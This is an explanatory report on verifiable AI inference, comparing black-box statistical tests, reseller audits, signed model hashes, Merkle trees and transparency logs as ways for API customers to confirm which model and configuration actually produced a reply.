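# Proving which AI model answered: attestation and verifiable serving compared with black-box monitoring

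## What does an API customer take on trust?

Verifiable inference is a set of techniques that let a company running an AI model prove to an outsider which model produced a given reply. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Most people and businesses that use large language models don't run one themselves. They send text to a provider, a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers and answers requests through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another). The customer picks a model by name from a price list, and the provider returns text and charges for it. Customers can study the replies to test whether the named model produced them, which researchers call black-box testing, or the provider can offer proof from inside its own systems. The two approaches differ a good deal in what they can establish and in what they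 cost.

Suppose a law firm sends a forty-page contract to a hosted model and asks which clauses let the other side leave early. The firm gets back three paragraphs of text, a field repeating the model's name, and a count of the tokens used. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The name field doesn't prove which model answered, because the provider fills it in. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on testing hosted models, treats the field only as something to record. Asking the model what it is doesn't prove it either, since a model can repeat whatever identity the provider has written into its instructions.

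The firm cannot see the weights, the learned numbers that make one model different from another, so it cannot tell whether the provider has loaded a smaller model or last year's. It also cannot see how many bits the servers use for each weight. The provider can change the system prompt, the text it places ahead of the customer's, without notice. If the model reasons before answering, the provider can reduce the amount of reasoning it allows when its servers are busy, or route the request to a cheaper model. It can drop the first twenty pages of the contract to save memory, or return a stored answer to a similar question from an hour ago. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving individual API replies, lists these cost-saving measures and several more, such as skipping some of the model's layers. Each saves the provider money, and none is noticeable in the text when applied to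 a small share of requests.

Customers also take the bill on trust, because most large providers charge for the model's reasoning as well as its answer but return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. In a sample call reproduced in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the customer received 326 tokens of answer, and the usage record listed 2,624 tokens of reasoning, about eight times as many. *CoIn* (2025), which proposes a way to audit such counts, reports that hidden reasoning makes up most of the cost in many cases. According to *Token Inflation* (2026), an auditor who cannot see the model, the software that splits text into tokens, or the run itself can only check whether the provider's own reports agree with one another. Its experiments covered three auditing schemes, and under the most permissive one a provider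 could overstate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection, billing for nearly sixteen times the true amount. The experiments are not evidence that any provider does this.

### How a reply comes about

The provider's software splits the contract and the question into tokens and runs them through the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. This produces a number called a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary. The better a token fits as the next one, the higher its logit. The software then picks a token, a step called sampling. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random or, at a setting called temperature zero, takes the one with the highest logit. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. When the draw is random, the same model can give a customer two different answers to the same question,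 so the customer can't tell from differing answers alone whether the model changed.

Quantization means storing or computing with the weights in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a provider can run the smaller version on cheaper hardware or serve more customers from the same machine. The lower precision introduces rounding error. Anera Labs, a firm that finances inference companies, gives a toy example in which a model scores "yes" at 12.031 and "no" at 12.028, and after a long run of low-precision arithmetic the scores come out as 12.02 and 12.03. At temperature zero the answer flips to "no", and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the changed word. With ordinary random sampling, and counting only those two words, the chance of "yes" falls by about a third of a percentage point, which is too small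 a change to notice by reading a few replies.

Serving a model at low precision is not cheating in itself. Anera Labs points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its V4 models for download in both 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so a 4-bit copy of one may be exactly what the developer released. Customers object when a provider uses a cheaper format without telling them.

Proposals for proving which model answered use some older tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, so two people who each hold a 140-gigabyte model can confirm that their copies match by comparing one line of characters. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message and that anyone can check, which ties the message to its sender. A commitment is a published value that fixes a set of weights without revealing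 them, so the publisher cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones. These tools alone do not prove which model produced a reply. A provider can publish the hash of one model and answer with another, and a signature on a reply proves only that the provider signed it.

### Four claims in one name

A model's name on a price list tends to carry four claims at once:

1. The servers hold the named weights.
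2. They run those weights in the named configuration, meaning everything else that shapes a reply: number format, hidden prompt, sampling rule, reasoning budget, routing.
3. This particular reply came from those weights in that configuration.
4. Nothing has changed since last month.

A provider can satisfy one of these and break the next. The clearest public case of the right weights running in a configuration customers would not expect is Anthropic's release of its Claude Fable model in June 2026, described in *Notes on Inference Integrity* by the research organisation Forethought. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, published with the release, that if an automatic classifier caught someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, the company would silently make the answers worse by modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal state while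 it runs) or doing a light extra round of training. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback, in which another model, Opus 4.8, takes those requests. Anthropic had disclosed its plan, but Forethought worries more about a company that would not disclose one. A change of prompt leaves the weights file and its hash unchanged, so checking the hash would not reveal it.

Even a provider with the right weights and configuration in place can send one request in ten to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of partial substitution, treats small fractions as the hard case and also the one that makes business sense, because the provider saves money while most replies stay genuine. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, diverting a tenth of requests cuts serving costs by 8%. Somebody could also edit the text after the right model has written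 it. Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, breaks a single call into four guarantees: the customer's input reaches the model unaltered, so do settings such as temperature, the requested model does the work, and its output comes back unaltered. Most discussion of the subject covers only the guarantee about the model.

Kind's scheme describes a single call and does not cover changes over time. Yet many customers care less about a model's origin than about whether the model they tested in October is still being served in December. Outside evaluators have the same problem. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an evaluator cannot confirm that the provider serves the public the model the evaluator tested. It may be easier to prove that a model has not changed than to prove its origin. If a provider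 could bind every reply to one fixed commitment, a customer would learn that the weights had not changed without knowing what the commitment stood for.

### Who might change the model, and why

A developer that serves its own closed-weight model, one with secret weights, has the most freedom to change what it serves, because nobody outside the company knows what the model's name refers to. Its motive for cutting corners is mostly to save money, especially at busy hours, but doing so would put a valuable reputation at risk. Cost had little to do with the Fable plan, though. Forethought also raises the possibility that governments will pressure developers to alter replies, as they have pressured social media companies, and notes that a hidden change could apply to one demographic group or one person.

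Hosts serve other developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several hosts sell the same model under the same name, so they compete on price and speed, and the obvious way to cut costs is to run the weights at 4 bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing resellers, calls that downgrade "the realistic covert cheat". Smaller models and fewer bits make inference much cheaper. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the risk of detection has so far been low, although an earlier study of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models found 11 whose output did not fit Meta's weights.

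Some of these mismatches are innocent. *API-TAIL* stresses that honest hosts choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting any of it. *Ventor-QTest* sorts provider behaviour into five classes, from honest operators whose software merely rounds or batches differently, through undisclosed quantization and servers that misbehave only sometimes, to substitution under a forged model name. In the worst class, the provider guesses which requests are tests and sends only those to the genuine model. Any checking method has to distinguish the honest class from the worst, or it will accuse honest hosts.

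A gateway is a reseller or router that passes requests from the customer to the provider. OpenRouter, probably the best known, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, 2026). It picks a provider for each request by price, speed or quality unless the customer pins one. A gateway can itself cheat, as in the opening example of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), where a routing service secretly swaps in another model to cut costs. An honest gateway can also pass on a false claim from an upstream host, because it sees hardly more of the host's servers than the customer does.

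When an intruder has broken into a provider's systems, the provider may sincerely believe everything it tells its customers and still be wrong. The security company Dragos put fake secrets in about two million prompts, waited for somebody to use them, and found that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting providers (Moore 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them (Constantin 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). OpenRouter dropped all three in November. The theft of prompts is far from evidence that these intruders changed replies. But an attacker got further at another provider, NEAR AI, and between 6 and 8 November ran malicious code through the software that serves its models (Miller 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).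 Such an attacker could plausibly alter the answers as well. A contract, an honest reputation and a signed statement from the provider would not protect customers against this, since the provider would sign in good faith.

### Open and closed weights

Almost every check is easier with an open-weight model because anyone can obtain the reference copy. An auditor can hash the official file, run it, and compare the results with the host's. In *API-TAIL*, for example, the auditor uses the weights to calculate how likely the reference model would have been to produce each token the host returned. The cryptography is also simpler because the weights don't need to be hidden. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model ran correctly, produces proofs that each reveal a little about the computation. This does no harm when the weights are public, but *Sable* estimates that about 20,000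 such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and a busy API answers that many requests very quickly.

An auditor with a reference copy of the model still can't learn the host's hidden prompt or temperature from it, and either one can make an honest host's replies differ from the auditor's.

A customer of a closed-weight model has nothing to compare its answers with. Song notes that a checker needs the weights, the full text the model saw and the random seed used for sampling to repeat a run. An API customer cannot supply the full text because it includes the hidden prompt and the hidden reasoning. Any proof must also protect more than the weights. Song says a developer will want to keep secret details such as the number of layers, the number format and the routing of work inside the model.

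A customer can check a proof that Llama 4 Maverick answered against the model's weights, which thousands of people hold. A closed model's name refers to whatever its developer says it does, and no independent copy exists to check a commitment against. The developer can show only that it still uses the weights it committed to on some earlier date. This proof becomes useful once someone the customer trusts has tested the model under the same commitment, because the test results then apply to the replies.

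Providers and researchers have developed four kinds of method for checking which model answered. With signed hashes, the provider signs a fingerprint of the weights, and sometimes of each request and reply, so that customers can hold it to a recorded claim. In re-execution, someone who has the weights runs the same request again, for every reply or for a random sample, and compares the result with what the provider returned. In hardware attestation, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor or GPU that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and the hardware signs a statement of which code is running there. In a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider commits to a model and then proves mathematically that this model produced the reply, as Anthropic's FlashProve prototype did in 2026 for the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick.

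## What can outside testing detect without the provider's help?

A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model can send the API some prompts and study the replies. One reply shows very little, but a few hundred form a pattern that auditors can compare with replies from a copy they trust. That copy is the official weights on their own machine for an open-weight model, or the developer's own API for a closed one. An auditor can therefore test a reseller of Claude against Anthropic's API. Outsiders have no independent copy to test Anthropic itself against, so they can only check whether its API's behavior has changed over time.

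### How a test on replies works

The usual tool is a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to the reference copy, then measures how much the two sets of replies differ. Model equality testing, a version that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2024, compares pairs of replies by counting the positions where they have the same token. If replies from the same set agree more often than replies from different sets, the sets differ.

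Some gap between the API's replies and the reference's will appear by chance even if both come from the same model. The auditor therefore mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two new groups, measures the gap again, and repeats this about a thousand times. If the real gap is bigger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the API and the reference differ. This test wrongly flags an honest provider about 5% of the time. Its power is the chance that it catches a real difference, and a power of 5% is no better than guessing.

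### Quantized copies

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the main kinds of test against a hypothetical provider trying not to get caught. The provider could serve an 8-bit copy of the model, mix genuine and substitute replies at random, spot well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, or withhold technical data from the API.

Tests that used only the text of replies were poor at detecting 8-bit copies. The team trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four open-weight models, but the classifiers chose correctly between original and copy only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. When the team asked models about themselves, the models usually gave the right family and developer but got details such as their size right less than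 5% of the time. Model equality testing detected the copy less than 20% of the time on smaller models, even when every reply came from it. The test did better on larger models, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when only 20% of replies came from the copy.

A provider might argue that a copy is harmless if nobody can tell it from the original. This is fairly persuasive for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge exam at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits, but less so for the 8-billion-weight version, whose score on competition mathematics fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

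*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose queries look like ordinary traffic. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real user conversations, sends each to the API once, and generates 100 replies per prompt on a local reference copy of the model. To score a reply, the auditor finds where each of its tokens ranks in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then averages the logarithms of those ranks. For each prompt, the auditor then finds the percentile of the API reply's score among the 100 local scores. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the API runs the same model, but tend to bunch up if it runs a different one, and a standard statistical test measures the bunching.

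Zhu and colleagues reported the test's power averaged over every substitution rate from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three small models, it was 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64. For 8-bit copies, it was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13, so the test mostly missed the 8-bit copies. Hidden prompts designed to switch off a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

Among commercial hosts, two serving a small Llama model differed from the local copy in over 96% of trials, compared with 9% for the same model on a different GPU in the laboratory. Model equality testing also flagged a Mistral host in every trial. The host's API was omitting the space at the start of each reply, and the rate fell to 21% once the team restored it. The missing space had barely affected the rank-based test.

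### What token probabilities add

Some APIs return, with each token, the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates, usually as logarithms. These carry far more information than the text. If quantization moves the chance of a word from 60% to 59%, an auditor who counts words in the replies needs on the order of 10,000 of them to detect the change, while one who has the probabilities can see it directly.

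An auditor with the official weights could run the same prompt and compare the probabilities, but they don't match exactly even when the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues got different probabilities from the same weights when they changed the GPU or the serving software, and across 100 prompts at temperature zero, no commercial API's text exactly matched their local copy's. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server also processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the contents of the batch affect the rounding. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a mildly quantized copy can fall within it. Four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, including Anthropic, returned no probabilities to compare.

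Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, averaged out the noise. They repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the top log probabilities. They then compared the mean of each value on two dates. On small open-weight models, this detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for model equality testing. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular hosts) and detected nine changes across 14 endpoints at one host and 11 across 71 at another.

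Averaging removes random variation but not steady differences between two machines. The method is therefore good at detecting that something changed but much worse at showing that a host runs the official model, since a new GPU or a software update also counts as a change. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities, and in the study only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter did.

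### Why partial substitution is expensive to catch

Suppose a provider sends a fraction q of requests to a cheaper model. Write P(y) for the chance that the genuine model gives reply y, and R(y) for the chance that the substitute does. The customer sees the mixture

Q(y) = (1 − q)P(y) + qR(y),

and subtracting P(y) from both sides gives

Q(y) − P(y) = q[R(y) − P(y)].

Every difference between the API and the genuine model shrinks by the factor q. Now let the auditor give each reply a score, and let the substitute's average score differ from the genuine model's by Δ. In the mixture the average moves by only qΔ. The average of n scores has a random error of about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual scores. To see the shift, the auditor needs it to be some multiple z of that error:

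qΔ ≥ zσ/√n, which means n ≥ z²σ²/(q²Δ²).

With everything else fixed, the number of replies needed to detect substitution grows as 1/q², where q is the fraction of requests the provider diverts to another model. If 100 replies are enough to detect full substitution, detecting a provider that diverts 10% of requests takes 10,000, and detecting one that diverts 1% takes a million. Zhu and colleagues reach the same scaling another way, with a test whose required sample size is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the two distributions.

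An auditor could plausibly afford a million replies. At $12 per million output tokens, the figure Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, a million replies of 30 tokens cost about $360 plus the prompts. But a test this sensitive also picks up a missing space or a different rounding order, and these can easily move the average by more than 1% substitution does. Extra samples don't help, because they reduce only random error.

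Detection takes fewer queries if the substitute sometimes writes something that the genuine model practically never would, because a single such reply is enough to identify it. If half the substitute's replies are telltale in this way and q = 1%, one reply in 200 is telltale, and about 600 replies give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The number of replies needed then grows as 1/q. *IRIS*, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, uses this by asking for random digits and short random strings, because different models tend to produce different ones. Between pairs of different commercial models, the median number of queries needed was roughly 64 when 5% of replies came from the substitute and 8 when 40% did.

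The condition is strict, though, because keeping false alarms at 5% over 600 replies requires the genuine model to produce a "telltale" reply less than once in 12,000. The auditor needs a lot of reference data to establish a rate that low. In the same experiments, 54 of 272 model pairs were too alike for the method to separate reliably, and many of these were closely related models. A quantized copy is about as closely related to the original as a model can be, so the 1/q² sample requirement probably applies to the substitution that hosts have most reason to try.

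### What audits of resellers have found

Three teams published audits of resellers in 2026, and all found endpoints that did not behave like the model on the label.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8%) failed a fingerprinting test, which matches answers to a set of crafted questions against a database of known models. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprinting test at all three services, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 83.8% through Google's own API. Running the right weights with a much smaller reasoning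 budget could explain the gap, but Zhang and colleagues say accuracy figures cannot establish the cause.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial gateways. Its classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of replies from the official API. Across the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and three were below 50%. Two of the ten gateways also charged more for GPT-4o than their own published prices and token counts implied, one by 62.8%.

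Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask models about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what they know. A model tends to give the same answer to such a question every time, often a wrong one, and other models seldom make the same mistakes. The researchers flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, and six of the seven were sold as Claude. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 in a cheaper and a more expensive tier. The cheaper tier was flagged at five of them and the more expensive tier at one. An audit costs under a dollar, even for GPT-6 Astra.

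False alarms may have inflated these failure rates. Fang and colleagues ran rival tests on honest endpoints with ordinary variations, such as a customer-support prompt or a slightly higher temperature. Model equality testing raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, and the fingerprinting tool that Zhang and colleagues had used did so in 19 of 30. Fang's own method raised none, though the team had reason to favour it. Zhang and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of only 3% for the fingerprinting tool, on endpoints they set up themselves. Their 45.8% figure may well be too high, but a faulty test would not easily explain a drop in accuracy from 84% to 37%.

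The resellers in these audits are also not typical of the industry. There is less evidence about established hosts of open-weight models, and it suggests less serious problems. *IRIS* compared hosts of one open-weight model on OpenRouter and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which it attributes to quantization and differences in numerical software. That doesn't show which host, if any, departed from what it advertised.

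### How a provider can evade the tests

The simplest way for a provider to evade a test is to recognise it, as in the worst of the classes that *Ventor-QTest* lists. If the prompts are fixed and published, the provider needs only a lookup table. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each reference model, and Zhu and colleagues use everyday prompts sent once each. Both methods make recognition harder but do not rule it out. A provider might instead route by customer account. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

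Providers can also train the cheap model to imitate the expensive one's answers to fingerprinting questions, which researchers have shown to be feasible. Another option is to return less data. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers restricted access to token probabilities and related controls after researchers used them to reconstruct hidden details of the models. The providers had a good reason to do this, but it left auditors with less data.

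None of these tests can detect overbilling for hidden reasoning. Suppose two providers run the same model, and at both it reasons for 2,000 tokens and returns the same paragraph. One provider bills for 2,000 hidden tokens and the other for 20,000. Because the paragraphs are identical, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two providers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that detecting such overbilling is impossible with ordinary API access.

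## What does a signed model hash establish?

As a first step toward giving customers something to check besides its replies, a provider can publish a signed hash of the model's weights, so that everyone agrees which file the model's name refers to. Software publishers have long done this with programs, and a few AI companies have done it with models since 2025.

### How a publisher signs a model and a user checks it

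A large open-weight model is a folder of files. The weights usually fill dozens of them, and the rest hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for signing such a folder, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The model publisher's software hashes every file, typically with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. It lists each file and its hash in a manifest, signs the manifest with the publisher's private key, and stores the signature in a separate file so the model files don't change.

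A user downloads the folder and the signature file and runs one command. The tool checks the signature with the publisher's public key, then hashes each downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest. If even one bit of a weight file has changed, its hash no longer matches. An attacker could rewrite the manifest to fit the altered file, but would still need the publisher's private key to sign it.

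The check is only as reliable as the user's reason for trusting the key. The standard accepts a bare key or a certificate that the publisher issued to itself, but neither identifies the signer unless the user already knows the key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that many organisations' security policies discourage self-issued certificates.

### Checking one piece at a time

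To check a file against a single hash, a user has to read the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this. The publisher cuts the file into small blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. The root is 32 bytes long, and changing any bit of the file would change it.

Take a 400 GB model cut into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes). It has about 98 million blocks, which are the leaves of the tree. Since 2²⁶ is about 67 million and 2²⁷ about 134 million, a tree that joins hashes in pairs needs 27 levels. To check one block, a verifier needs the neighbouring hash at each level, s₁ to s₂₇, and computes

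h₀ = H(block), then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) for i = 1 to 27,

where H is the hash function and each pair goes in its left-to-right order. The block is genuine if h₂₇ equals the published root. The neighbouring hashes come to 27 × 32 = 864 bytes, so a verifier can check any 4 KB of the model without holding the other 400 GB. To pass off a false block, a forger would have to find two inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for SHA-256.

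Working systems often use wider trees. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models inside secure hardware, joins 128 hashes at a time because 128 hashes of 32 bytes fill a 4 KB block. For the 400 GB model, this cuts the tree to four levels. The verifier reads up to 16 KB of hashes per block instead of 864 bytes, but needs only four disk reads. The tree adds about 0.8% to the model's size. Packaging the 554 GB model Kimi K2 this way took Tinfoil less than 14 minutes, and a publisher needs to do it only once per version.

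### Transparency logs

A valid signature does not show that everyone received the same file. A publisher, or an employee or thief with access to the key, could sign an altered copy under the same name and give it to selected customers. Both copies would pass the check. A transparency log, which is a public record that its operator can add to but not edit, makes this kind of replacement visible.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, includes such a log in its signing method, which its *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends as the default for models. The publisher's training software proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the log. The publisher distributes the model with a proof that the log contains the entry, so users can still check the signature after the certificate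 expires. This proof is short because the log is itself a Merkle tree. The tree also lets anyone who saved an old root check that the current log still contains all the old entries.

The log doesn't prevent anyone from signing a bad model. In Sigstore's example, a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name. If the company monitored the log, it would find an entry it did not make. The release is harder for outsiders to detect, because a second entry for a model may be an ordinary update.

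### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM released signed models that October with Granite 4.0, according to Crouse (2025), *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes the feature as experimental. Users check versions up to 4.2 with Sigstore, but for version 5.0 onwards they use a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and IBM's instructions don't involve a log.

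Model hubs, the sites where developers share models, have moved more slowly. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's hub Kaggle automatically signed models at upload with the uploader's account identity and logged every signature. Hugging Face marks signed uploads as verified on its website. But a user who asked in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys* where to find other people's public keys, to check those signatures independently, was told that the site had no such feature yet.

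Few of the servers that load models seem to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, found that publishers sign their models but that checking on the serving side is still manual. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares only checksums, and according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users check the signature themselves in a separate step. A checksum catches a damaged download, but not an attacker who replaced both the file and the checksum.

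### From a signed file to a served reply

API customers never download the weights, so they can't check them against the hash, and a host can publish one model's hash while running another. The host could also attach the published hash to every reply, since the server can send any text. To connect the hash to a reply, something outside the provider's control, such as secure hardware, has to check the weights as the server loads them, or the provider has to prove that it computed the reply with those weights.

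Providers could also sign their replies. Anera Labs describes a receipt that ties together the model identifier, the configuration, hashes of the request and the reply, the time and the token count. This would prove what the provider claimed. Song dismisses such receipts as statements by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The objection is sound against a provider that cheats its own customers, because a provider that overstates its hidden reasoning tokens would sign the inflated number.

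Receipts would do more against resellers. If OpenAI signed each reply, a service that passed off a small open-weight model as GPT-5 could not produce a valid receipt, because it doesn't have OpenAI's key. The receipt would need to cover the model name and the exact request the reseller forwarded. Otherwise the reseller could reuse an old receipt or buy the reply from a cheaper OpenAI model. Covering the exact request is awkward for honest gateways that reformat prompts.

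Receipts would also help an auditor of an open-weight host. Suppose the host signs a receipt that identifies the weights by hash and lists the settings. If the auditor reruns the request and gets a very different result, they can show the receipt to a third party, and the host can't plausibly claim that the auditor invented the reply. The auditor still needs the rerun to detect the cheating, but the receipt is a signed record of the host's false statement.

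Commercial practice falls well short of this. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes signing every output and writes that no production system yet does so in a way that ties the output to a model version and its training data. Anthropic does sign the reasoning blocks that its API returns, so the API can confirm that Claude wrote a block when a customer sends it back later in the conversation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, classes this as a check for the provider's own use, because third parties can't use it to verify where the text came from.

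### Version names and fingerprints

Most API customers have only the model's name, and companies promise different things about it. Anthropic makes the firmest promise in *Model IDs and versioning*, which states that each model ID refers to one fixed version whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update. An improved version gets a new ID. The same page adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and may slightly alter the model's behavior, so the promise is narrower than the word "configuration" suggests.

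Google writes that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Names ending in "latest" move to each new release, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI offers snapshots, which let customers lock in a version. Its older snapshots had dates in their names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, with the same undated name as the model. OpenAI's undated names have pointed to different versions over time. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to the August 2024 version. The reply was a hand-typed table of names and the versions behind them. A transparency log would have shown when the name changed versions, because it records when each entry was made.

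OpenAI has also returned a `system_fingerprint`, a short code representing the backend configuration that ran the model. Customers could record it and watch for changes, but it was never very informative. According to the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer who called the same GPT-3.5 model four times got two different codes, probably because OpenAI was running several configurations at once. OpenAI's API reference now marks the field as deprecated, along with the `seed` setting, which customers could use to request the same random draws. Customers who want to know whether a model has changed must therefore rely mostly on outside tests.

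Unlike these labels, a hash changes when the weights change. A company can replace the weights and keep the name gpt-6-astra, but the new weights will have a different hash. The customer still has to trust the company to hash the weights it actually serves.

### One model, many hashes

Hashes are also stricter than customers need. Re-splitting a 400 GB model from 80 files into 100 changes nearly every file's hash without changing any weight. Liu and Tsai (2026) found subtler cases in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A newer version of a conversion program produced identical weights but wrote different descriptive data into the file. Another program records the folder path of one of its inputs, so two people who keep their files in different places can produce the same weights but get different hashes. One remedy, which Liu and Tsai used, is to hash each block of weights separately from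 the descriptive data. Tinfoil instead starts from one exact version of the model on Hugging Face and puts the files in a standard layout, so that anyone can rebuild the package and get the same root hash.

Quantized copies are harder to verify because a developer usually signs the full-precision weights, while many users run a 4-bit copy that someone else made. That person can sign the copy, but the signature shows only who made it. To show that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes.

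Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of files in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded enough about how the publisher made the file for an outsider to repeat the process with certainty. The main omission was the build environment (the compiler, processor type and rounding settings), for which the format has no field.

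Those details matter because quantization searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. Occasionally this leads the search to a different scale, which changes the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same original and get different files.

The zero makes the situation look worse than it is. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four of the repositories, and reproduced one using only what the publisher's pages stated. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the list of model parts the publisher had kept at higher precision, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on an x86 processor. One compiler setting made the x86 and ARM results match, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.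 Publishers could plausibly disclose this much with little effort. They would also have to publish their calibration data, the statistics that guide the search, because recomputing it gave slightly different numbers and changed 141 of one model's 335 blocks of weights.

Accepting a copy that nearly matches leaves room for tampering. In the same study, random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for ordinary rounding differences, and a targeted edit to one part of the model evaded the statistical check. Even an exact match doesn't protect against a malicious original, because the copy reproduces whatever was in it.

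These files are mostly for local use, but customers have the same problem when a host does its own quantization. A customer can look up the developer's hash for DeepSeek's official 4-bit release, but if the host made its own 4-bit copy, the customer has to trust the host about what the hash refers to, unless the host publishes its quantization recipe and someone repeats the process.

### Closed models

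Outsiders can use a closed model's hash only to check that the weights have stayed the same. Tinfoil lets companies that run private models on its hardware offer this check to their users. An outside evaluator testing a closed model through its API can't confirm that a published hash belongs to that model. Someone would have to compute the hash on the developer's machines, or the server would have to prove that the hash matches the model it is running.

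A hash of the weights doesn't reveal changes to the hidden prompt, so Song's proposed commitment also covers the prompt, the number formats and the sampling rule. A developer could record each new commitment in a transparency log without disclosing the model, and outsiders could then count and date the logged updates.

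## How can a response be checked by running the model again?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can check a reply by sending the same request to their own copy and comparing the two answers. This lets an auditor check individual replies that a host gave to real customers, instead of looking for a pattern across hundreds of test prompts. The comparison is difficult because the same model often produces different text when it is run twice on the same prompt.

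### Why honest runs differ

Random sampling can make a model's replies to the same prompt differ, and a checker who wants to repeat the draws needs the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. But replies vary even without random sampling, at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different replies when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where they give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

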